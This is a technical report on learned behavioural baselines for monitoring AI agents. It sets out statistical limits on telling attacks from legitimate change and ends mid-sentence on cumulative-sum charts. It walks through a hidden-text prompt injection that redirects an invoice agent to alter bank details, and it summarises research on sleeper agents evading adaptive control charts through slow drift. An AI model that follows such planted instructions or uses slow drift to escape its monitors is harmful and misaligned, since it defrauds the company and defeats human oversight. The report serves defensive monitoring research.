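# Telling attacks from legitimate change in learned behavioural baselines, and the role of human approval

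## Learned baselines and what a deviation says

Behavioural baseline monitoring is a computer-security method. Software learns from past records how a user, a program or an AI agent normally behaves, and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from that pattern. Here, an AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox or query a database. The learned model of normal behaviour is the *baseline*, and it may describe one agent or a group. A *deviation* is observed behaviour that the baseline scores as unlikely.

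The method appeals to defenders because nobody has to describe an attack in advance. But because a baseline is learned only from usual behaviour, it does not record what anyone had permitted, so a new tool or a new model version can set off the same alarm as a stolen password. Someone, called the *approver*, then has to decide whether the changed behaviour may become part of the baseline.

### Building and using a baseline

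A security team might want a baseline for an agent that reads a company's supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders and queues them for payment. The team first chooses the entity (this agent alone, or all the company's finance agents together) and then the features, meaning the quantities to measure, such as calls per day, tools used, data touched and times of day. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends choosing features by type of agent, since one generic threshold gives either false alarms or missed detections. A customer-support agent might need a count of outbound emails, and a coding agent a count of commands executed.

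Next, the monitor computes the baseline from a *reference window*, a stretch of past data. Over 90 days, the invoice agent averaged 200 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and used the same three tools throughout.

The agent's behaviour is then scored against the baseline. On Monday it makes 260 calls. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of (260 − 200) / 20 = 3. The agent also uses a fourth tool, which edits the bank details in supplier records. If the team has set its threshold at 2.5, the call count alone raises an alarm.

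A score of 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its rarity depends on how the daily counts are distributed. If they follow a normal curve, chance produces a day of 260 calls or more about once in 740 days. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/d² of values lie d or more standard deviations from the mean, which for d = 3 is one day in nine. Chance alarms also increase with the number of features monitored. With the threshold at 2.5, a company with 500 such agents and ten features for each would get about 31 alarms a day from chance alone, even if every feature followed a normal curve.

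The fourth tool does not fit on this scale at all. Its count was zero on each of the 90 days, so its standard deviation is zero and the division fails. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an optional monitoring component that handles many features together. Over a sliding window of 20 events it records how often the agent used each tool, how varied the parameters were and how the calls were spaced in time, adds some statistics on the auditing system's own recent verdicts, and collects all this in a vector φ. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ:

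D = √[(φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and λ is a constant added along its diagonal. The constant keeps the formula computable when some feature never varied, but its value also largely determines how high the first use of a new tool scores. The vector has two entries per tool plus seven others, so it grows from 13 numbers to 15 when the agent goes from three tools to four, and the old mean no longer has the right length.

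Teams also choose whether the window moves. A *fixed baseline* keeps the reference window it had at the end of the learning period. With an *adaptive baseline*, the monitor continually recomputes the baseline from recent data. Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring product, uses adaptive baselines. According to Microsoft, it compiles a user's baseline afresh each time it needs one, from a lookback period that differs by activity. Microsoft elsewhere gives the range as 10 days, for uncommon activities, to 6 months, both for the user and for the user's peers. An adaptive baseline saves the team much manual retraining, but it exposes the monitor to *baseline poisoning*, in which an attacker feeds it data that teach it to treat malicious behaviour as normal.

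### From Denning's model to AI agents

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, set out the general scheme in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her working hypothesis was that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally, and that this abnormal use leaves traces in the audit records. The model has subjects (users, or processes acting for them), objects (files, programs, devices), audit records of what subjects did to objects, and profiles, which this report calls baselines. Rules update the profiles and produce an anomaly record when behaviour departs from one. One of the statistical tests she proposed compares a count with its mean and standard deviation, as in the invoice agent example above. She used Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often this test would be triggered by chance. She also listed as an open question whether anomalies caused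 by intrusions could be distinguished from those with other causes.

SRI built the scheme into working systems. According to SRI, its NIDES monitor adaptively learned what was normal for users, groups, remote hosts and the whole system, and flagged significant deviations as *potential* intrusions. Researchers in the 1990s applied the same idea to single programs, building a baseline from the short sequences of requests that a program makes to the operating system.

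The commercial names came later. Kaspersky's *UEBA (User and Entity Behavior Analytics)* dates the label "user behaviour analysis" to 2014, when analysts wanted a category for rating security vendors. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the consultancy Gartner coined the longer term in 2015 to cover servers, routers and other devices as well as people. Current products compare an entity with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. How to interpret a deviation is less settled. Microsoft's reference page for Sentinel first describes activity outside the normal range as "anomalous and therefore suspicious". The method can support only the weaker statement further down the page, about machine-learning detectors, that anomalies "don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior by themselves".

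In 2025 and 2026 the scheme spread to AI agents with little change. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, now computes a baseline of an agent's normal activity and flags deviations, including a spike in sign-ins and access to resources the agent does not usually touch. These two closely resemble the invoice agent's deviations. Researchers have also begun to examine what agents do between sign-ins. *Skynet* (2026) looks for anomalies in whole workflows across several agents, because an attacker can spread a malicious task over them so that each step looks acceptable on its own. But coverage is still thin. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) counts over 14,000 public code repositories tagged as servers for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and describes the resulting traffic as largely unmonitored by learned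 detectors.

### Why agents change more often

A conventional program can fail or be compromised, but its ordinary behaviour stays within what its programmers wrote. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) contrasts this with agents, whose proposed actions are probabilistic and depend on context, with a long tail of rare actions that are hard to anticipate. An agent's baseline is therefore wider to begin with. It also goes out of date faster, because an agent has more parts that can change.

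Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, represents an agent as six components: the model, its prompts and policies, persistent memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and governance constraints. A change in any of them can change behaviour, so an agent may act differently even though its model has not changed. Lonkar adds that agents increasingly make such changes themselves, based on their past interactions. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) likewise predicts that agents will acquire abilities and retire old ones after deployment. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how often these changes happen.

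Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a count of changes for one agent that conducts live job interviews. The firm's code repository shows 27 dated groups of changes between 26 March and 31 August 2026, about one every six days. Three deployments, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, put behaviour-changing work into production. A monitor that started a 90-day reference window the day after the April deployment would have finished learning less than a week before the 16 July deployment, and the next came 13 days later.

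The interviewer's reliability, as scored by human reviewers, also changed materially between deployments. Zhang and Esposito point out that a vendor can alter a model while serving it under the same name, and that the repository did not record configuration kept elsewhere. They estimate that after about five weeks, uncounted change between deployments makes an evaluation as uncertain as the largest deployment effect does, though they call the figure imprecise. The estimate comes from one firm's quality ratings rather than security logs, so it can't be used to predict how quickly the invoice agent's call counts would become outdated, but the study does show that a list of deployments can miss real change.

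### Five causes of a deviation

Lasting change in behaviour, sudden or gradual and whatever its cause, is *drift*. Other deviations are chance variation. An agent may have more work than usual one day, or the language model may happen to take a longer route to the same result, and the behaviour then returns to normal. A log of what happened is not enough to tell drift from chance variation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider cannot distinguish normal variation from a genuine shift unless it can replay the agent's choice of tools and its memory updates.

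A deviation can also come from a change in the agent's surroundings, even if nobody has edited the agent. If the company takes on a large supplier, for example, invoices go up and the agent does the same job more often. At the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

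An agent's behaviour can also shift through authorised change, where someone entitled to decide gives it a new tool or prompt. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) built a scoring system for edits to the text files that steer an agent, trained it to detect edits that make the agent seek sensitive data, and ran it on their own engineering assistant. The highest-scoring edit added functions for logging in to remote machines and setting up virtual ones. It was sensible to flag this edit, even though such functions are an ordinary addition to an engineering assistant. *Legitimate change* covers both authorised changes and those that follow from ordinary changes in the work.

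A fault can cause a deviation that is neither a legitimate change nor an attack. For example, if a connection keeps timing out and the invoice agent repeats each failed call, its call count might climb to 260 without anyone intending it.

The remaining kind of drift is *malicious drift*, which is caused by an attacker or by an agent pursuing an end that nobody authorised. Attackers can use the same channels as legitimate editors. Leshin and colleagues cite a March 2026 demonstration by Cisco researchers in which instructions planted in the memory file of Claude Code, a coding agent, changed its behaviour across sessions. They also judge that the vast majority of changes to such files are benign, so a defender has to find a rare malicious edit among many routine ones.

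Some threat lists don't clearly separate attacks from legitimate change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "model drift" as one of fourteen threat categories, alongside attacks such as prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). The sources of drift it lists are shifting inputs, online updates, refreshed search indexes and changed configuration, any of which can be part of normal operation.

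### The same Monday, told twice

In one version of the invoice agent's Monday, the finance team released a feature that morning that lets the agent update a supplier's bank details. Staff used to do this by hand. When an invoice carries new account details, the agent now looks up the supplier, makes some checks and calls the editing tool. These extra steps bring the day's total to 260 calls.

In the other version, nobody has released a change. The agent has had permission to use the editing tool since installation but has never used it. A document from a supplier contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent that the finance department has approved new account details for a list of suppliers and instructing it to check and update their records. The agent does so in 260 calls. This is a small variation on an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which text hidden in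 a product review tells an agent that the user has authorised a payment and that it should call the payment tool.

If the log records only the time of each call, the tool, the supplier record and whether the call succeeded, the two logs can be identical. Adding the new account numbers would not help by itself, since a number does not show who owns the account. The next section proves that no scoring rule that uses only the log can distinguish the two Mondays. The evidence that distinguishes them is outside the log. In the first version there can be a *change record*, an entry made outside the monitored system that states that a change was planned, by whom and when. In the second there is a supplier's document with a hidden line in it.

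### Four responses

The company can respond to Monday's alarm in four ways, none of which is right for both versions. It can ignore the alarm. It can grant a *time-boxed exception*, which permits a stated deviation until a stated date and leaves the baseline unchanged. It can *re-baseline*, which means replacing or retraining the baseline so that the changed behaviour counts as normal. Or it can contain the agent by cutting off its access.

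| Response | If a feature shipped | If the document held an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Work continues, and the alarm returns on Tuesday | Payments go to the attacker |
| Time-boxed exception | The feature runs without alarms until the date | So does the attack |
| Re-baseline | The alarms stop, as they should | Editing bank details counts as normal from now on |
| Contain | Suppliers wait for their money while staff investigate | The damage stops at Monday's edits |

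Products divide these choices differently. In Microsoft Entra, an administrator can dismiss a risk, which closes the alarm but lets the system flag similar activity again. This amounts to ignoring the alarm. Confirming the agent safe also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, which is close to re-baselining, though the interface shows it as a button alongside the others. The administrator can also disable the agent or confirm that an attacker has compromised it. Confirming a compromise blocks the agent's access if the company has set a policy to do so. None of these four options is an exception with an end date.

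AWS recommends an automatic first response when a deviation passes a set severity. Within minutes, the system should save the agent's memory and open sessions for investigators, revoke its credentials and notify the workflows that depend on it. AWS considers reliance on manual quarantine a mistake because an affected agent could run for hours before a human intervenes. For the invoice agent, an automatic response would stop the attack early, but it would shut off the finance team's new feature just as quickly. AWS recommends that more than one person then authorise the agent's return to work.

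## Theory: why a deviation does not reveal its cause

The company has to choose one of the four responses before it knows whether Monday's deviation is an attack or a legitimate change. A better detector would help only if attacks and legitimate changes leave different logs, and the size of that difference limits how well any detector can tell them apart. The invoice agent's logs are the same in both cases, so no detector can use them to tell which one occurred.

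### Authorisation is a fact about a decision

On the first Monday, the finance team had authorised the new feature before the agent made any edits. If the team had rejected the feature and a careless developer had released it anyway, the agent would have made the same 260 calls. The agent's behaviour depends on its code and the documents it receives, and may not reflect the decision behind them.

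*AIRGuard* (2026), which describes a way to control agents' actions at runtime, makes this point about single steps. Reading a file, changing a configuration or installing a software package can each look useful in isolation, but security depends on whether the task and the company's policy justify the step. An email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read, yet belong to someone who should not receive the message.

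Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether an action keeps to the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. The first has a yes-or-no answer that a system can confirm afterwards, for example by checking whether a payment went over budget. They argue that nobody can confirm the second in this way, because the evidence would be the user's state of mind. Feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge an action partly by how it turned out. A company's decision to release a feature is easier to establish than a private wish, because whoever makes the decision can write it down at the time. That record is evidence from outside the agent's behaviour.

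In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called the resulting problem in network monitoring a "semantic gap". A detector finds activity that it has not seen before, but the operator needs to know what the activity means. Sommer and Paxson criticised evaluations that show only that a detector finds departures from normal, since operators install these systems to find attacks. They also noted that what counts as acceptable activity depends on each site's policy.

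### A limit on every test

Suppose an analyst knows that the agent's behaviour has changed and wants to tell from the log whether the cause was an attack. Let P(x) be the probability that a legitimate change produces the log x, and Q(x) the probability that an attack produces it. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible logs. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of logs. The distance is 0 when attacks and legitimate changes produce every log with the same probability, and 1 when no log can come from both.

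Any test on the logs amounts to choosing a set A of logs and raising an alarm on those. Its detection rate is Q(A), the share of attacks it flags. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), which here means the share of legitimate changes it flags. Since the distance is the largest gap over all sets,

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The best test reaches this limit by flagging exactly those logs that are more probable under attack than under legitimate change. Deciding at random whether to flag some of the logs can't beat the limit, because a randomised test is an average of tests that are already subject to it. A more sophisticated model, such as a neural network, can't beat it either, because it still flags some logs and passes others.

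For example, suppose the only informative field is the time of day, and 5% of legitimate changes and 30% of attacks first appear outside working hours. The distance is 0.25. Flagging everything outside working hours catches 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate changes, and no other rule based on that field gives a larger difference between the two rates. Attackers who copy the timing of ordinary releases reduce the distance to zero.

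In the invoice agent's case, both versions of Monday produce the same log. P and Q each give that log probability 1 and every other log probability 0, so every term in the sum is zero, and so is the distance. Any test must therefore flag the two Mondays with equal probability. The argument also holds when the logs vary, as long as the hidden instruction leads the agent through the same steps, with the same frequencies, as the new feature does.

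A detector with equal detection and false-alarm rates is worthless for this purpose. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that flagging events at random achieves the same thing. Waiting for more data may help if P and Q differ slightly, because small differences accumulate. Over n independent days, the distance between P and Q can grow to at most n times its one-day value. For the invoice agent, the one-day distance is zero, so it remains zero however many days are observed.

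The monitor may still be very good at finding deviations. The fourth tool never appeared in the 90-day reference window, so both Mondays are easy to tell from ordinary days. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, shows how a monitor can find a deviation without being able to explain it. He proves that rule checks on single actions cannot reveal whether an agent still behaves as it did when its owner admitted it to the system, because an agent can change its mix of permitted actions without breaking a rule. He proposes measuring how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a reference fixed at admission.

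In Fernandez's worked example, the share of low-risk tools in an agent's actions fell from 72% to 26%. The rule check found no violation, which was certain in advance because none of the six tools in the simulation was on the forbidden list. The distance score was more useful, rising from 0.15 to 0.22, but it would have risen by just as much if the agent's owner had approved the new mix. The measure can therefore detect drift that the rules miss, but it does not identify who or what caused it.

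### Behaviour that is enough by itself

The log alone can rule out a legitimate change when it has probability zero under P, because no legitimate change could have produced it.

The clearest case is an act that no one could authorise. A company might have no procedure for letting an agent erase its own audit trail or send staff passwords to an outside address. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of rule a monitor can enforce by watching a single run of an agent. These include rules that keep the agent to the user's task, limit what it discloses to what people have consented to, and require a fresh check before it uses delegated authority. Once a run breaks such a rule, no later action can make it compliant, so a monitor that records the relevant fields can raise the alarm at that point. Somebody must still have written the rule beforehand,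 so even here some of the information comes from outside the agent's behaviour.

Decoy data work on the same principle. The company could add a fictional supplier to its records, with no invoices, orders or contact person. No real supplier could have asked for a change to this record, so an edit to its bank details is strong evidence that something is wrong. Reading the record is weaker evidence, because a new backup or search tool might legitimately read every record in the database.

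A physically impossible reading leaves fewer possible causes. If a sensor in a water tank shows the level rising faster than the pumps could fill it, the reading must be false. A change in how staff run the plant can't explain a false reading, but a broken sensor can, so the operator still has to work out whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

An attacker can often avoid all of these. The hidden instruction in the supplier's document is only to edit real suppliers' bank details, with a tool the agent has permission to use.

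### Richer logs and what attackers can imitate

The two Mondays may look identical only because the log has no field for the supplier's document, which contains the hidden line. Adding a field can never reduce the total variation distance, and it may increase it a lot. If the company stored every document and checked for white text on a white background, it could tell these two Mondays apart.

Pandey and colleagues found that richer logs catch more violations. They ranked monitors by how much they can observe, from almost nothing to multiple runs of the same agent, which can then be compared. The levels in between add information about the user's task, the origin of data, consent and delegated authority. The best monitor confined to one run at a time covered seven of the eight classes of violation they studied, though it could cover one of the seven only with some false alarms.

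The eighth class differs from the others because its violations show only when runs are compared. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may share which times a person is free, but not why the other times are busy. Suppose that it offers one free slot when a busy period is an ordinary meeting and a different free slot when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing them reveals that the confidential reason influenced the offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations, whatever model it uses. Nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the individual actions in such a pair, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

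This result concerns disclosure rules and assumes a monitor that never raises false alarms. A monitor that tolerates false alarms can catch some of the violations. The result also does not cover monitors that compare runs. Pandey and colleagues show that, for agents that behave randomly, any single observation could have been produced by some safe agent or by some leaking agent. Comparing many runs of such an agent can give statistical evidence of a leak, but this would not help with the invoice agent if the attack and the new feature produced the same runs with the same frequencies.

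The more general reply to the objection is that attackers can choose what to imitate. Once they know that the company scans for hidden text, they can instead send an ordinary-looking notice of new bank details, as real suppliers do. If the finance team has released its feature, the agent is supposed to act on such notices. The supplier and its bank know whether the account belongs to the supplier, so a phone call to a number already on file would be more useful than another field in the log.

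Some fields are harder to fake than others. An attacker can easily copy the order and timing of tool calls. Tracking where each value came from makes imitation harder, but *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that decides which of an agent's effects to release, assumes that the agent may follow planted instructions but will not deliberately transform values to hide their origin. Only confinement still works against an agent that hides origins this way. The monitor also needs a reference for what the user intended, and *Kairos* notes that people can rarely specify this fully in advance.

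Recording the agent's reasoning has a similar weakness. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how agents respond to impossible tasks and claims of authority, points out that reasoning traces can show that a model noticed a conflict, but not that it was sincere or had no hidden goal.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates what happens when imitation is complete, using an experiment on payment fraud. Solozobov monitored about 590,000 transactions without access to the labels that mark each one as fraudulent or genuine. The monitoring detected a change in all five time windows when the transactions' features were altered, but in none when only the labels were changed, even though the labelled fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. This result followed from the design, since the monitoring received the same features as before. The experiment is best read as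 a demonstration of the limit, and it does not show how often real fraudsters manage to leave the features unchanged. Solozobov recommends regularly checking a sample of true outcomes, which again means getting information from outside the monitored data.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing drift detectors could not tell real drift from drift that an attacker simulates with false data. They proposed a detector designed to resist such data, but the detector can work only to the extent that the false data differ measurably from real drift.

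*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and listed 13 open questions. One is how monitors can distinguish an agent's legitimate adaptation of its goals from adversarial drift without greatly restricting its useful autonomy. Another is how they can distinguish legitimate learning from beliefs that an attacker has planted. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the studies they selected, so the list does not prove that nobody has an answer. The bound does show, however, that no monitor can distinguish attack from legitimate change by behaviour alone if the imitation is perfect. How close real attackers come to perfect imitation is an empirical question.

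### How many alarms are attacks

Even a detector that separates attacks from legitimate changes fairly well can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Overlooking this is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson considered a hypothetical computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of the flagged records come from an intrusion. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson assumed these frequencies rather than measuring them. The share is not very sensitive to the detection rate. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions reduces it from 66% to 58%.

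In that setting a better detector might solve the problem, since most harmless records may look nothing like an intrusion. A better detector would not help where legitimate changes look just like attacks. As an illustration, a company might make 40 legitimate changes to its agents each week, suffer one compromise a year, and have a monitor that flags 90% of each.

The company then makes 2,080 legitimate changes a year, of which the monitor flags 1,872. It also flags an average of 0.9 attacks a year. The security team therefore handles 36 alarms a week and waits an average of 13 months for one caused by an attack. The odds that a given change is an attack are 1 to 2,080 both before and after an alarm, because the monitor flags attacks and legitimate changes at the same rate.

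*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every alarm is expensive while ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies in response. Waiting is useful if later signals differ between attackers and ordinary users, but an attacker who imitates an ordinary user well prevents that difference.

Outside information can change the odds that an alarm is an attack. Suppose the team compares each alarm with the company's change records and finds a matching entry for 95% of legitimate changes, but for no attacks. That leaves about 94 flagged legitimate changes a year unexplained, along with the same 0.9 attacks. About one in 100 unexplained alarms is now an attack, and the team has fewer than two unexplained alarms to investigate each week.

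The improvement comes entirely from the records. A record is missing for 100% of attacks and 5% of legitimate changes, so a missing record multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. If the record counts as part of the log, the total variation distance between the two cases rises from zero to 0.95. To be as useful, a test based only on behaviour would have to flag 90% of attacks and only 4.5% of legitimate changes, which the bound rules out when the two behave alike.

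The benefit to a company depends on how complete its records are. If they covered only half of legitimate changes, about one unexplained alarm in 1,000 would be an attack. For AI agents, 95% coverage may be optimistic, given Zhang and Esposito's warning that a vendor can alter a model without changing its name. The records must also be kept where an attacker can't change them, so a note in the agent's own memory saying that it has permission doesn't qualify. According to research cited in *The Troy Moment*, agents may later act on false permissions stored there.

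The calculation so far also assumes that attacks never have a change record. But if an attacker gets malicious code into an approved release, the company's own record for that release covers the attack, and a team that investigates only unexplained alarms will never examine it. The table gives the yearly figures, including a case in which half of all attacks arrive through the approved release process.

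| Alarms the team examines | Legitimate changes flagged | Attacks flagged | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 1,872 | 0.9 | 1 in 2,081 |
| Only those without a change record | 94 | 0.9 | 1 in 105 |
| Only those without a record, if half of attacks have one | 94 | 0.45 | 1 in 209 |

In the last case, the team could also check a random sample of the alarms that do have a record. About 1,780 alarms a year would have one, and only about one in 4,000 of those would be an attack. The team would therefore need to examine something other than the log and the existence of a record, such as whether the code that went live is the code the approver reviewed.

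## Theory: fixed and adaptive baselines under slow change

In both versions of Monday, the invoice agent's behaviour changed within a day and set off an alarm. Behaviour can also change gradually over months. Whether the monitor then raises an alarm depends heavily on its reference window, particularly on whether that window moves.

### Control charts

The score of 3 that the invoice agent received on Monday comes from a tool of factory quality control, the *control chart*. According to IEEE's *Control charts*, Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The chart plots a measurement against time. It has a centre line at the process average and two limits, conventionally three standard deviations above and below. In general the limits are

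μ̂ ± k·σ̂

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference window, and the operator chooses k. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If the data follow a normal curve and the window is long, a stable process crosses the limits by chance about once in 22 points for k = 2, once in 370 for k = 3 and once in 1.7 million for k = 5.

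Factories usually want a process to stay as it was, but an agent's work often changes for good reasons. Suppose the company keeps adding suppliers, and the invoice agent's typical count rises by 0.2 calls a day as a result. After a year, the agent makes about 273 calls on a typical day. Against a fixed baseline with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, that day scores 3.65, and most days raise an alarm. An adaptive baseline from the previous 90 days has a mean only 9 calls below the typical count, so the typical day scores about 0.4 and the growth goes unnoticed.

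A reference window can also grow. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) describes a "self-starting" chart, which adds each observation it accepts to the reference data and discards nothing. Such a chart adapts more slowly over time because each new observation is a smaller share of the reference data.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models in this way. The chart would track a score for an important property, such as how often the model refuses requests. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie also notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn, and cites work that examines adaptive baselines in detail.

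### How a lasting change becomes normal

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) begins with a lemma about absorption. Suppose the monitored values are independent and share one distribution, then all shift by the same amount at some moment, and the baseline uses the last w values. Once w steps have passed since the shift, the probability of an alarm is exactly what it was before.

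After w steps, every value in the window has shifted by the same constant, and so has the value being scored. This raises the mean by that constant and does not change the standard deviation, so (x − μ̂)/σ̂ stays the same. The monitor can detect the shift only while the window still holds some values from before the shift.

In practice the alarms may stop much sooner. If the invoice agent makes 260 calls every day from Monday, and the monitor includes those days in its 90-day window, the score falls from 3 on the first day to 2.44 on the fifth, below the company's threshold of 2.5. The mean has risen by fewer than 3 calls by then, so most of the fall comes from the standard deviation, which the four unusual days have raised from 20 to 23.5.

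The company could prevent this by keeping flagged days out of the window. A sudden change would then keep raising alarms until someone decided what to do about it. But excluding flagged days does little against a change so slow that the monitor never flags it.

### The slow-change theorem

Helm and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit absorption. They consider a group of agents that question one another and remember the answers. Some are *sleeper agents*, which behave normally until a certain time and then sometimes give answers chosen by the attacker. The monitor summarises the whole group's answers as one number per time step and plots it on an adaptive control chart.

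The attacker wants to move the group by more than some displacement δ from where it would have been without the attack. Under the theorem, for any δ below a ceiling and any failure probability η, some pattern of planted answers succeeds with probability at least 1 − η, provided there are enough sleeper agents. At each step of the attack, the probability of an alarm stays as close to the ordinary false-alarm rate as the attacker likes. The proof keeps the expected number of planted answers constant while extending the attack over more and more windows, so the change within any one window shrinks towards zero.

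The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Without an attack, the monitored values are independent draws from one continuous distribution.
- Extreme values are rare in that distribution.
- The expected displacement is proportional to the expected number of planted answers, up to a limited total.
- The displacement becomes more predictable as the number of sleeper agents grows.
- At each step, the effect on the monitored number shrinks as planted answers become rarer.

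The ceiling exists because the third assumption limits the total. A longer attack neither raises the ceiling nor makes success more certain. Certainty depends on the number of sleeper agents, which must be at least (2σ²/δ²) ln(2/η), where σ measures how much the displacement varies by chance.

This is an existence result and does not give the time an attack would take on a real system. Helm and colleagues assume the conditions on displacement instead of deriving them from observed agents. They acknowledge that independence fails even in their own simulations, and say without proof that the result extends to values that depend on recent ones. The first assumption also rules out legitimate drift, which is the reason for using an adaptive baseline.

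"Undetected" also has a limited meaning, because the theorem bounds the probability of an alarm at each step separately. Chance alarms continue during the attack, and an analyst who counted alarms over its whole length might still find slightly more than chance would produce.

### The trade-off and the conjecture

Helm and colleagues draw a general trade-off from this. They want a monitor that raises no more false alarms than usual when agents learn from genuine changes, and that also detects adversarial drift. An adaptive baseline meets the first requirement but, by the theorem, fails the second. A fixed baseline fails the first, because if legitimate change moves the average by more than k standard deviations, more than half of later points lie outside the limits. The paper puts the probability of an alarm near 1, which is right for a run of several points but not for a single one.

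They also state that a fixed baseline meets the security requirement, but their proof covers only the two failures. The claim needs qualifying because a fixed baseline detects drift only if the drift becomes large enough to cross its limits and the attacker was absent while the monitor was learning.

They conjecture that under suitable conditions no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary, but nobody has proved this. The total variation bound settles only the case of perfect imitation. The conjecture would matter most for attackers who imitate legitimate drift imperfectly, and the bound allows some detection of those attackers.

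Helm and colleagues also suspect that for any fixed attack strategy there is a monitor that can detect it, just as for any fixed monitor there is a strategy that evades it. The detection half is more favourable to defenders, but it has not yet been stated formally, and the theorem establishes the evasion half only for adaptive baselines. Even if the detection half is true, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy may not be able to choose the right monitor.

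### What the simulations found

In the main simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions from memory. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so the others had good reason to keep learning from one another. A fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300 gave repeated false alarms, whereas with an adaptive baseline of 200 steps, the values mostly stayed within the limits.

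Helm and colleagues then turned one of the five agents into a sleeper. From step 400, it gave a planted phrase in up to 75% of its answers. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When the increase took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the values and the attack largely escaped detection. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The honest agents recovered part of their lost accuracy after the sudden attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

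They estimated how often the chart would raise an alarm by running 100 simulations each of no attack, an attack that increased over 100 steps, and an attack that increased over 800 steps. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple program that copied planted answers 80% of the time, roughly the rate they had seen with the real model. The window was again 200 steps, so the faster attack lasted half a window and the slower one lasted four windows.

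The 100-step attack sharply increased alarms whether the limits were set at 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations. The 800-step attack caused fewer alarms at each setting, but Helm and colleagues describe it as nearly indistinguishable from no attack only when the limits were at 5 standard deviations. That setting is so lenient that a chart would also miss many faster changes. The evidence for evasion would be stronger if it came from the usual setting of 3.

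A larger set of simulations did use limits of 3, again without a language model and with a slower attack. In a network of 100,000 agents, each linked to about 1,000 others, 100 sleeper agents got their planted answer into the memories of 57% of the honest agents. The chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without an attack. In smaller networks, it raised slightly more alarms during several takeovers, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

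The slow attack was sometimes visible. When the agents had only 50 questions to discuss, a single sleeper agent reached every honest agent, and in networks of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Helm and colleagues could measure that increase because they had matched runs without an attack, which a company with one live system does not have.

Their charts also had the advantage of measuring behaviour on a scale fitted to the whole run, including steps that a live monitor would not yet have seen. A live monitor would have to fix its scale during a reference period, and an attacker active in that period could distort the scale.

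### Cumulative-sum charts

An ordinary control chart judges each point by itself, so it is slow to detect a small lasting change. Stricter rules for reading the chart help, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that they also make false alarms much more frequent. It recommends charts that combine past observations. The best known is the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, it keeps a running total of deviations from a target and signals when the total becomes too large. For increases, the total at time t is

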